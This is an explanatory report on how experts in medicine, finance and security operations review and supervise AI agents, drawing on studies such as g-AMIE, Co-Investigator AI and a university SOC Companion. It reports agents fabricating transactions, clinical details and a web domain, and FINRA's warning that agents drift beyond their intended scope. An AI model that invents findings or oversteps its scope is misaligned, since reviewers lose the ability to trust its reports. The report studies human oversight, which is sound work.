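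Other edits were more useful. The overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up and improved its follow-up recommendations. But their edits generally worsened its test recommendations, which were already good. Many edits simply shortened the text, often by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis.

Some omissions also remained after the review. In a scenario about a stomach ulcer, the overseer added safety advice to g-AMIE's message but did not specify a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that often causes ulcers, or give the name and dose of the acid-reducing drug. Both groups of clinicians included these details in their final plans.

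A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the cases were sound. The overseers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but the raters considered the overseers' decisions appropriate in only half of the scenarios. In another 43.3%, the raters thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately. The raters may not always have been right, since they and the overseers could have imagined different clinical settings, and some edits served purposes the ratings did not cover, such as billing.

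The trial does not show how often the overseers caught faulty drafts, because these percentages cover sound and faulty drafts alike. It took place entirely by text, with actors and constructed cases. The overseers had no special training for the task, and the researchers expect training and familiarity to improve the results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors. The arrangement ensured that a licensed physician made each decision, but the trial gives no evidence that the physician's review improved g-AMIE's diagnoses.

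### Live supervision in a clinic

Google also tested AMIE with real patients, this time with a physician watching every conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a primary care practice in Boston. This version was a single agent that moved through five phases, so the study is evidence about live supervision but not about overseeing a team of specialist agents. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

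Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients which diagnoses were possible, as topics to discuss with their clinician. A review after the conversation would have come too late to stop a harmful statement from reaching the patient. One of seven internal medicine physicians therefore followed each chat over a video call, on which the patient shared their screen. The supervisor's own camera and microphone were off. The supervisor had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

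- someone seemed at immediate risk of harm;
- the conversation caused the patient significant distress;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

After each chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient to answer concerns and correct any errors.

The supervisors did not stop any conversations, but they stepped in three times to address the patient. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still in the future. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's peer-reviewed publication in October. That month, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reported that supervisors corrected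 or added to as many as six chats.

Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging but does not rule out a meaningful risk. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. None of the patients needed an emergency referral, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognize one who did. Patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have affected their behavior. Every conversation was supervised, so the study cannot show how much difference supervision made.

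This kind of supervision takes a lot of clinicians' time. Each physician supervised one conversation at a time, from start to finish, and stayed for the discussion afterwards. A different clinician then saw the patient. Supervisors also had to help some patients log in and share their screens, and conversations with older patients often took longer. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, but about 7% of those enrolled still could not finish because of problems with their devices. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement resource intensive but suggest that it could serve as a gold standard for safety.

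Other services have tried to use less of a clinician's time. Mo is a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner rates each of its replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. The physician doesn't have to watch continuously, but a patient may read a poor reply before anyone corrects it. Designs such as Tiered Agentic Oversight go further and use AI agents to decide which cases need a more capable reviewer.

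The clinicians who later saw the patients in Boston could have provided a second check, because they were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they reported not having had a chance to read this material. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. Clinicians found the material helpful in 75% of the other 44 surveys, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. The supervisors rated AMIE a little higher, as a resident-level tool, but warned that clinicians might rely on it too much or fixate on its first suggestion.

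That warning is reasonable because AMIE's top diagnosis matched the final one in only 56% of cases, although the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on its list in 90%. Its confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its diagnosis was right, so a supervisor could not have used confidence to decide which cases needed more attention. Raters who did not know the source judged AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans to be about as good overall as the clinicians', but they found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of medical records, physical examinations and, in many cases, AMIE's summary.

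AMIE has changed considerably since these studies. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from August 2026 that speaks with patients by video and runs on Gemini 3 models. A talker agent holds the conversation, a planner agent keeps track of possible diagnoses and what to ask next, and a perception agent notes signs such as a cough. In 100 scenarios with patient actors, physician raters judged it as good as or better than primary care physicians at taking histories, diagnosis, management and physical examination. The actors preferred the physicians for rapport.

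The newer, spoken version might be harder to supervise. Its talker agent answers quickly, but its planner agent updates its reasoning at most once every 10 seconds, so a reply may rest on a slightly outdated plan. g-AMIE's guardrail agent could check each text reply before the patient saw it. Checking spoken replies the same way would add back a delay that the designers worked hard to remove.

### Checking a summary for a tumor board

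Blondeel and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists spent an average of 82 minutes preparing for a tumor board and pathologists spent 144. Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator divides this preparation among agents for patient history, radiology, pathology, cancer staging, clinical guidelines and clinical trials. Clinicians use it within Microsoft Teams and can export the results to Word or PowerPoint.

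The patient-history agent's timeline cites the medical record, so an oncologist who doubts a date or a test result can check the source. The citations do not help the oncologist find facts that the agent left out.

Blondeel and colleagues measured omissions by comparing the patient-history agent's summaries with those that clinicians had presented for 71 cancer patients. A language model split each summary into individual facts, rated their importance and judged whether the other summary contained them. For highly important facts, the agent's summaries had a recall (the share of the clinicians' facts that they included) of 0.84, and they covered 94% of those facts at least in part. Recall was 0.66 when the agent had generic instructions instead of ones written for tumor boards. The clinicians' summaries contained 816 highly important facts, so the agent's summaries missed roughly 50 entirely,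 or about two for every three patients.

The agent's summaries were also much longer, with 4,322 facts to the clinicians' 1,573. The agent seems to have invented few of the additional facts, because individual notes in the records supported 96.3% of what it wrote. Most of the rest were conclusions it drew from several notes, for example that a patient had multiple operations. These may be correct, but a clinician has to read several notes to check them.

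About a quarter of the facts in the clinicians' summaries, such as one patient's fatigue during a cycle of chemotherapy, did not appear in the records that the agent received. Some may have been missing only because the hospital had removed notes to protect patients' privacy. The researchers left the missing facts out of the comparison, which is fair to the agent but makes its summaries look more complete than they would in a meeting. A clinician who knows the patient would still have to add what the records lack.

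The results are approximate because the judgments of the language model used for scoring, about whether a summary supported a fact, matched those of medically trained reviewers 88% of the time. Blondeel and colleagues did not measure how much time the summaries saved, how much editing they needed or whether clinicians noticed the errors. They suggest that future studies examine preparation time and editing.

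### Disagreements among specialists

Summarizing a case is much easier than deciding what to do about it. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collected 611 cases from recorded tumor board meetings on YouTube and tested whether AI models could reproduce the discussions. The best score was 3.43 out of 5 for matching a specialist's answer to a question from the meeting, and 2.78 for matching the board's conclusions when simulating the whole discussion. Another AI model did the scoring. The first test included only open-weight models, so the strongest commercial models might do better on it.

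One meeting shows what a specialist can contribute. A participant proposed more radiation to the area around a patient's prostate, but withdrew the idea when the radiation oncologist pointed out that the area had already received 71.8 gray, a high dose. The board eventually agreed to monitor the patient instead.

Some teams of agents report certain disagreements among their members. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team with separate agents for medical notes, endoscopy images, radiology reports and laboratory results. If the endoscopy and radiology agents' estimates of a tumor's stage differ by more than one level, the software adds a warning and prompts the coordinating agent to recommend a tissue examination. A one-level difference does not trigger the warning, even though it can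 change the treatment.

Three senior oncologists rated the team's reports at 4.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.76 for a single model that received all the records at once. The largest gain was in reasoning. But the oncologists graded reports on past cases and did not use them to make decisions, so the ratings do not show whether a physician would notice the warning or act on it.

### Whether visible steps help physicians judge

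Showing physicians how an agent reached its answer seems to increase their trust. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), three physicians evaluated 315 cases and compared an AI that showed its reasoning steps and tool results with models that did not use tools. They trusted the AI that showed its work more, and for treatment planning they preferred its reasoning in about 90% of cases. But they also relied too much on some of its wrong answers. With only three physicians, the exact figures may not generalize, but this overreliance is a reason not to treat trust as a sign of good oversight.

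A record of an agent's steps is more useful if a physician can test it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that chooses only from a fixed set of options at each stage and records the evidence available at the time and the probability it assigned to each option. A clinician can approve, modify or reject the order it proposes. After a missed diagnosis, reviewers can go through the decisions one by one, as hospitals do when discussing cases that went badly.

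The paper also suggests removing a test result from the patient's chart and running the agent again. If the recommendation stays the same, the agent probably wasn't relying on that result, even if its explanation implied that it was. The evaluation used only past cases, so trials with practicing clinicians are still needed to find out whether they would use the record, how long that would take and whether it would change their decisions.

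## What happens when finance professionals review the work of AI agents?

When a US bank suspects that a customer is laundering money or committing fraud, it must send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. The hardest part is the narrative, which explains who did what, when, where and how. The bank normally has 30 days from detecting the activity to file, or 60 if it can't identify the suspect, and it must not tip off the customer. FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 and 315 minutes.

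*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that drafts the narrative for an investigator to correct. The researchers first tried giving the case data to a single model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3. This worked reasonably well for simple cases. When a case involved several suspects, overlapping crimes or a long transaction history, the models invented transactions and conversations, even when told not to add information. Checking and correcting the drafts took so long that it cancelled the time saved by drafting. The researchers give no figures for this, and both models are now very old, but with any model, a fast draft saves time only if checking it takes less time than writing it would have.

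### From an alert to a draft

Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises an alert about an elderly customer whose account has started sending large sums to a new payee abroad. Co-Investigator AI first organizes the transactions, account details and risk signals into summaries. A privacy filter masks names and other sensitive data before the data goes to an outside language model.

A crime-type detection agent then looks for warning signs, such as unusual logins or payments, and uses conventional machine-learning models to estimate how likely each type of crime is. In this case, it might rank elder financial exploitation first and a romance scam second.

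The planning agent is the orchestrator. It uses the ranking to decide which of seven specialist agents to run. They look for:

- transactions that suggest fraud;
- unusually frequent or large payments;
- payments involving high-risk or sanctioned countries;
- suspicious wording in messages and transaction notes;
- activity from unexpected locations;
- signs that someone has compromised or misused the account;
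- patterns of false payment disputes.

Another agent searches news reports and sanctions lists. A writing agent combines the findings into a draft that includes its reasoning and confidence scores. The software restores the masked names so the investigator can check them.

Next, a compliance agent compares the amounts, dates, countries and identities in the draft with the original data. It also checks that the draft reflects the specialists' findings and contains what regulators require. If the compliance agent finds a problem, a feedback agent asks the investigator to review it. The investigator edits the draft, and the feedback agent uses the edits to improve later versions.

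The compliance agent can catch a plausible but wrong amount by comparing it with the transaction record. The final checker in Singh and Pawar's financial analysis team could not make this kind of comparison because it could not see the company filings. The compliance agent is less able to notice evidence that no agent looked for. If the crime-type agent misses a crime, the planning agent may not run the specialist that would have found the evidence, and the draft could match every finding and still omit the crime. The investigator can ask for further analysis, but has to suspect the omission first.

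The system also stores past narratives, and the compliance agent uses approved ones as a reference for new drafts. This makes reports more consistent, but an error that an investigator overlooks could be repeated in later reports.

### How investigators rated the drafts

Six experienced investigators from a financial technology company rated the system's drafts from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for the time they could save. The average was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for time saved. Among individual components, detecting unusual locations scored highest, at 5.00. Analyzing financial transactions scored lowest, at 3.50, which matters because transactions are the core of most reports.

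Naik and colleagues conclude that the system saves investigators around 61% of their time, but they did not time the investigators. They got the figure by converting the investigators' rating of 3.06 out of 5 to a percentage. With this method, even the lowest possible rating would count as a 20% saving. The "perfect accuracy" the paper reports for detecting unusual locations is also a top rating from the investigators, not a measured detection rate.

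The researchers also built an automated test that scores the agents' drafts against narratives that investigators wrote. They report consistently high scores but give no figures and no comparison with drafts from a single model. They also don't report how many false statements the drafts contained, or the investigators' catch and false-correction rates. The ratings suggest that experienced investigators found the drafts a moderately useful starting point, but they don't show whether dividing the work among agents solved the original problem, the time it took to check a draft.

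### One agent or several for checking credit memos

Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, measured missed errors and false alarms directly, although without human reviewers. The task was to check credit memos, the documents in which a lender's staff set out the case for granting credit. A program wrote 300 memos of about 1,100 words each and planted errors in most of them, so Liu knew the right answer to every check. Each memo had to meet six requirements:

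- The income used to judge affordability matches the monthly income stated under employment.
- The approved credit limit is the same throughout, and any change to it leads to that amount.
- Sums involving monthly income are correct.
- Any figure for the credit limit as a multiple of income follows from the stated limit and income.
- Statements about repayment agree with the six-month repayment history.
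- The stated length of employment is possible given the applicant's age and the age at which they finished education.

Some errors came with an explanation that made them harder to spot. One memo listed the applicant's monthly income as NT$37,000 (New Taiwan dollars) but tested affordability using NT$31,700. The explanation given was that NT$5,300 of non-recurring overtime had been deducted. The arithmetic was right, but the explanation contradicted other facts in the memo.

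Liu compared a single agent that checked all six requirements at once with a team of three agents, running on the same model, that checked two requirements each. The team might do better simply because it used the model three times, so Liu also ran the single agent three times on each memo. Liu scored these repeated runs in two ways, counting either the flags that appeared in at least two runs or those that appeared in any run.

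The table gives the share of errors caught, then the share of correct items wrongly flagged. The Qwen models are small open models, and the Claude models are commercial models from Anthropic.

| Model | One agent | Team of three | One agent run three times, two must agree | One agent run three times, any flag counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 25.4% | 58.9% / 14.0% | 85.4% / 35.1% |
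| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% / 4.7% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 84.0% / 4.8% | 95.6% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 84.3% / 0.3% | 92.9% / 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 99.7% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.1% |

With the three weaker models, the team caught more errors than the single agent. It also raised more false alarms with all four models, though the increase for Haiku 5.5 could be due to chance. If missed errors and false alarms count equally, the two effects nearly cancel out. The team also processed more than twice as much text as the single agent. A single Sonnet 5.5 agent caught almost every error, so dividing the work could only add false alarms.

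Running the single agent three times was a better use of the extra computing than running the team. With both Claude models, counting a flag from any of the three runs caught more errors than the team did, and the overall balance of catches and false alarms was also better. The comparison is less reliable for the Qwen models because Liu used a more random setting for their repeated runs.

Results differed widely between requirements, which the overall figures don't show. With Haiku 5.5, dividing the work raised the share of repayment errors caught from 80% to 99%, but lowered the share of income-multiple errors caught from 70% to 63%. A credit officer deciding what to recheck by hand would need the figures for each requirement.

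The results also depend on the instructions. Liu told every agent to consider each requirement only once and explain its finding in at most three sentences. In a test on 100 memos without this instruction, the Qwen3.5 27B team caught almost no more errors than the single agent, and its false-alarm rate was 12 percentage points higher.

### What the false alarms mean for the reviewer

The planted errors affected 37% of the checks, which is far more than a lender would normally see. Suppose instead that a credit officer is responsible for 1,000 memos, with six checks each, and that 2% of the 6,000 checks should find an error. That makes 120 errors. If Haiku 5.5 performed as it did in Liu's test, the officer would receive roughly the following flags:

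| Arrangement | Errors flagged, out of 120 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 99 | 78 | 56% |
| Team of three | 105 | 145 | 42% |
| One agent run three times, two must agree | 101 | 16 | 87% |
| One agent run three times, any flag counts | 112 | 171 | 39% |

The team would find six more errors than the single agent, but the officer would have 67 more false alarms to clear, or about 11 for each additional error. That could be a good trade if a missed error leads to a bad loan and a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss, but less so if the officer gets used to most flags being wrong and starts dismissing them without looking. Requiring two runs to agree would remove most of the false alarms and still catch slightly more errors than a single run.

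The calculation probably makes the team look worse than it is. In Liu's test, the Haiku 5.5 team flagged 28 items that were correct under the requirement being checked. But in 17 of these cases, the sentence it quoted was wrong under a different requirement, so a credit officer who checked the alarm would have found an error. Without such cases, the team raised 11 false alarms and the single agent 14. These mix-ups only happen when the memo has a real error elsewhere, so they would be much less common when errors are rare. With Qwen3.5 9B, the team still raised far more false alarms than the single agent after the same adjustment (260 compared with 166).

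The agents raised some false alarms because they had not been told what the others were checking. The Sonnet 5.5 agent responsible for checking that income figures were consistent kept flagging a sentence that added a housing allowance to monthly income. The single agent did not make this mistake, because it also had the separate requirement that covered such sums. When Liu showed each agent the requirements assigned to the others, false alarms fell from 15 to 3 with Sonnet 5.5 and from 28 to 15 with Haiku 5.5. The Qwen3.5 9B team did not benefit.

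Reviewers who know the field can also help remove false alarms at their source. Qwen3.5 9B flagged more than half of the correct income multiples because it treated rounding to one decimal place as an error. A credit officer would recognize that the rounding is harmless and could ask the builders to change the instructions, instead of dismissing the same alarm in file after file.

The officer also can't assume that everything the agents leave unflagged is correct. Of the 279 memos with errors, a single Haiku 5.5 agent left at least one error unflagged in 105, and a team of Haiku 5.5 agents did so in 74. Liu also tested only whether agents could find contradictions and wrong sums within a memo. Finding a debt that the memo omits, or judging whether the loan is sensible, requires other records and knowledge of lending.

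### What a loan reviewer can do in CredWise

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype designed to help a person decide on a loan application. The prototype gives the reviewer three separate kinds of evidence. A statistical model estimates the probability that the applicant will default and shows which factors raised or lowered the estimate. A search tool finds relevant passages in the lending policy, and a database tool provides figures about the lender's other loans. Keeping the evidence separate makes it harder to mistake an AI-written explanation for a rule in the policy.

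The reviewer makes the final lending decision and can disagree with the prediction. Users can also ask questions, which a routing agent sends to the appropriate tool. Tiwari does not describe a way for the reviewer to correct an applicant's details and rerun the prediction, edit the summary, or record why they disagreed. A reviewer who noticed that the stated income was wrong could still decide on the loan, but would have to guess how much the error had affected the prediction. Investigators using Co-Investigator AI have more influence over the agents' work because they can edit the draft and send it back for another round.

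Reviewers' ability to disagree with the model is important because its predictions are often wrong. Tiwari trained the model on loans from the online lender Lending Club and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. It flagged 22,091 of them as likely defaults. A reviewer who rejected all of the flagged loans would have turned down 16,342 (74%) that borrowers repaid. The model also missed 35% of the loans that did default.

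The estimated probabilities are also only slightly more accurate than giving every applicant the average default rate. On the Brier score, which measures their error, CredWise scored 0.127 and the average rate 0.133. Interest rate had the most influence on the predictions. Lenders set interest rates partly according to risk, so a high estimate may partly reflect the lender's earlier judgment, and a reviewer should not treat the two as independent evidence.

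Tiwari tested the tools separately. The policy search ranked the right section first for 26 of 28 questions, the router chose the right tool for 43 of 45 requests, and the database tool passed all six of its tests. Tiwari checked the complete package of evidence for only one applicant, and only to confirm that all its parts were present. No loan officer took part, so it is unknown whether separating the evidence leads to better decisions.

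### Why one good result is not enough

A reviewer may find an agent's work less accurate from one day to the next, even if nobody has changed the agent. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a single financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. Depending on the run, it met between 105 and 123 of the 149 grading criteria.

One recurring mistake was reading a company's filing for the wrong financial period. This happened in six of the seven runs for Amazon, and in some but not all of the runs for three other companies. An analyst who checked only a successful run for one of those three would not have known to look for the mistake in the next run.

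Reviewers can still use the errors they find to improve the agent. The researchers examined 20 failed answers to a separate set of questions and judged that 13 needed better instructions, 3 better tools and 4 a better model. A firm could therefore fix many failures without waiting for a new model. But it would have to test each fix on new questions. One series of changes raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on the questions used to develop them, but by only 1.5 points on new ones, which is within the range of chance. The researchers all work for the company Alomana, and the 20 failures came from just nine questions, so the proportions may not hold for other agents.

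### What the US brokerage regulator advises

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. It first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

Three of the risks in *GenAI*, FINRA's chapter on generative AI, directly concern expert oversight. Agents may act without a person validating or approving their actions. Their reasoning may involve so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace or explain. General-purpose agents may also lack the knowledge needed for complex, industry-specific tasks. These risks make one another worse. An experienced investigator can make up for what an agent doesn't know about money laundering, but only if they see the work before it takes effect and can trace the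 agent's reasoning.

FINRA suggests that firms consider where people should review agents' work, how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, and how to record and restrict their actions. FINRA (2025) states that the report creates no new legal requirements. But FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Firms must already have a reasonable system for supervising their business and a written program against money laundering, and they remain responsible when an agent does part of the work.

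*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, drew on FINRA's conversations with brokerage firms about agents. It reported that agents were moving from discussion into early practical use. Firms were beginning to explore agents that investigate possible fraud, monitor alerts for money laundering and market manipulation, and carry out trades, with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert warned that agents lack human employees' tacit knowledge, which people learn from experience and may never write down. The post names no firms and gives no error rates, so it does not show how well employees supervise these agents.

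*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) covers FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026. A quarter of firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, though this includes uses that do not involve agents. FINRA warns that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound invented information. It suggests giving them narrow access to systems, logging their activity in detail, and making clear who has the authority to shut them down.

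It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, making payments and changing customer accounts. That would rule out the trading agents that Ruppert described in January, but a team like Co-Investigator AI could still work because it produces a draft for an investigator to edit.

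## What happens when security analysts supervise agents that investigate alerts?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for signs of attack. Its monitoring software raises an alert when activity matches a known warning sign or looks unusual. An analyst then decides whether the alert points to a real attack or is a false positive, meaning something harmless set it off.

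Analysts usually work in tiers, as Ndichu, Ban and colleagues explain in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). Tier 1 analysts assess alerts first and pass anything suspicious to tier 2 analysts, who investigate it. Tier 3 analysts search for hidden threats and examine the evidence attackers leave behind.

Nearly all security alerts are false positives. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large center, where only about one alert in 10,000 came from a real attack. At that rate, a tool that caught every attack and wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless alerts would still leave analysts about 100 false alarms to clear for each real attack. Many analysts cope by skimming alerts or suppressing whole categories of them, which gives skilled attackers ways to avoid detection. Agents could take over much of the evidence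 gathering, but if an agent wrongly dismisses an attack, the mistake is hard to find among thousands of correct dismissals.

### One alert, from the first query to the verdict

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested a workflow that divides an investigation among three roles, all played by the same language model. The researchers don't consider the roles full agents, because much of the sequence is fixed. The test alert concerned a web server and contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". The researchers supplied half an hour of the server's logs from a research dataset, taken from either a period with an attack or a quiet one.

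The investigation goes through five steps:

1. A fixed query counts the recorded events and lists the most frequent warnings and the network addresses involved.
2. The investigator agent plans what to look up next. It can choose up to four ready-made queries, such as which computers triggered the most warnings, and write one database query of its own. It must also choose keywords, such as "failure", to search for in the server's text logs.
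3. Ordinary software runs the plan. It accepts only database queries that read data, and returns at most five rows for each.
4. The summary agent condenses the results and estimates how confident it is.
5. The verdict agent reads the summary and calls the alert malicious, benign or uncertain. It can also ask for one more round of investigation.

In one example, the agents found 286 failed logins to one account from the same address. The verdict agent called the alert malicious with 90% confidence and recommended resetting the account's password and requiring a second login step. An analyst would receive the verdict, the reasons for it and these recommendations, and could look up the stored query results.

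The analyst would also notice that the address was 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to refer to itself, so it can't identify an outside attacker. The summary agent had still listed it as an indicator of compromise, a detail that security teams use to recognize an attacker elsewhere.

Eilertsen and colleagues ran each of four models 100 times on each set of logs:

| Model | Attack called malicious | Attack called benign | Quiet period called benign | Quiet period called uncertain |
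|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 14% |

No model ever identified the attack when the verdict agent received only the alert and the first query's results, so gathering more evidence made a large difference.

GPT-5-mini looks best when judged only on the attack, but it would save analysts almost no time. It labeled every quiet period uncertain, so a person would still have to investigate every false positive. Qwen3 would clear most of the false positives, but it also dismissed the attack in 3 of 100 runs. Eilertsen and colleagues argue that an uncertain verdict is better than a wrong one. That is reasonable, but the more verdicts are uncertain, the more work is left for the analyst.

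These percentages mostly measure consistency, because every run used one of the same two half-hour periods. Other attacks could be much harder to recognize. The models were also small and are now old, and no analysts took part. The verdict agent sees only the summary, so it can't consider a decisive log entry that the summary agent leaves out, and better models might not remove this weakness in the design.

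### An agent in a working operations center

Hahn and Mamoon (2026) point out that analysts often distrust new tools, which can disrupt their work without making it much faster. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by learning the job first. Two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts at a large university's security operations center during a 14-month study. They built an AI assistant, the Companion, for the tasks that they and their colleagues were doing by hand. The Companion is a single agent, so the study shows how analysts review an agent's work but not how they supervise a team of agents.

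A typical alert says that a device on the university network contacted a suspicious outside address. The analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, works out which device was using that internal address at the time, and finds the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the one before, and analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. The Companion does these lookups and drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with a verdict and a recommended action.

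The researchers gave the agent read-only tools, so a bad investigation wastes time but can't lock an account or change a log. The language model runs on a computer inside the security operations center (SOC), which keeps internal addresses and people's names within the university. Analysts can watch each step as it happens, ask questions, add information or rewrite the agent's instructions.

Six analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets (the case files for alerts) between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of them handled 100 of the tickets. Use was voluntary, and the SOC's managers limited it to experienced analysts to reduce the chance of errors going unnoticed.

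The analysts readily delegated the evidence gathering and much of the writing, but not the decision. They used some or all of the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 final reports (91%), but agreed with its verdict in only 72 cases (67%). They removed its recommended action in 34 cases, and in most of those they kept nearly all of the investigation. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over 10 months. These analysts mainly wanted help making sense of data and gathering context.

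Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the Companion lacked. The Companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same service, which lets people make a program on their own computer reachable from the internet. The Companion treated each alert as unusual, but the analysts knew that students at the university often use the service.

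The analysts were probably right about most of these, but this is unconfirmed because nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. The service also has malicious uses, and one such alert mentioned a known hacking group that relies on it. An analyst who has closed 14 of these alerts as harmless might not look closely at the fifteenth. In seven other cases, the Companion called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. The researchers consider one of these a clear error by the Companion and the other six judgment calls. Four of those six involved traffic that the firewall had already blocked.

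### Evidence that an analyst can check quickly

In the first four weeks, the analysts used the Companion on only three tickets. Its reports gave correct results from the lookup services, but only as text, so the analysts couldn't tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the lookup. One analyst insisted on checking everything by hand.

The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of the web page behind each lookup to the report. The model handles only text and can't produce such an image, so a screenshot is good evidence that the result is real. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of later reports. By the last four weeks of the recorded period, they were using the Companion on about 48% of the SOC's tickets. Other changes, such as new instructions and growing familiarity, may have contributed, but the analysts' attitude changed noticeably when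 the screenshots were added.

A screenshot can't show whether the Companion looked in the right place or drew the right conclusion. In the one clear error described above, the alert linked to a known piece of malware as background. The Companion looked up the malware and reported it as if it were on the university's computer, though it had found no sign of the malware there. An authentic screenshot of the malware's page would make that mistake look better supported.

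In another case, the Companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. It looked like every other finding in the report, and the analyst learned it was made up only by asking where it came from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant, but it is a single case, and analysts sent the Companion a message after the opening request on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

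The time savings are uncertain. The three main users thought the Companion saved them about 30% to 50% of their time. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with their own estimate of about 15 minutes by hand. Another took a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimate of 10 to 20. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes, longer than the 8 minutes they had estimated for a routine ticket but within their range for a complex one. The recorded times include interruptions, so the true savings could be larger. But the analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked ones that suited it.

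Writing the report with a model seems safer than leaving it to the model. According to Banstola and colleagues, Kramer and colleagues compared the two approaches with 18 analysts and 50 real security incidents. Summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. Working with the model could reduce the analysts' effort and make the summaries more readable and consistent.

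### What practitioners fear and what they do about it

Toward the end of the university study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The remark shows that the tool was useful, but many people in the field worry about this kind of dependence. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations, including analysts, engineers and managers, and asked each one to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," and the main concern was that over-reliance could let an attack go unnoticed.

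The practitioners mostly blamed human factors for over-reliance. Analysts with less expertise trust suggestions more, and tired or hurried analysts accept them as a shortcut. A model can produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Sharing a decision with a model can also make analysts feel less accountable for it. One manager described how over-reliance might develop. The tool works well, so people skip a review, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to delegate. A few practitioners admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

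Some thought only experts could reliably notice a model's mistakes, but others found the tools most useful for junior staff, who might miss those mistakes. The university SOC avoided this problem by giving the Companion only to experienced analysts. That may keep mistakes out of the tickets, but it doesn't show how a newcomer would learn to judge the agent's work.

Practitioners recommended more safeguards than they used:

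| Proposed safeguard | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|
| Having people check output before it takes effect | Several described this as normal practice, but a few did not always do it |
| Letting the model look up the organization's own documents and past incidents | Almost everyone suggested it, but only one person reported using it |
| Training a model further on security data | Nobody had done it, and many lacked the data or expertise |
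| Keeping models on the organization's own servers to prevent leaks | Almost everyone thought it would work, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models |
| Rules about what staff may enter into a model | Employees at one company got around them by forwarding data to their private email |
| Explanations with sources | Many wanted them, but some warned that a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing |

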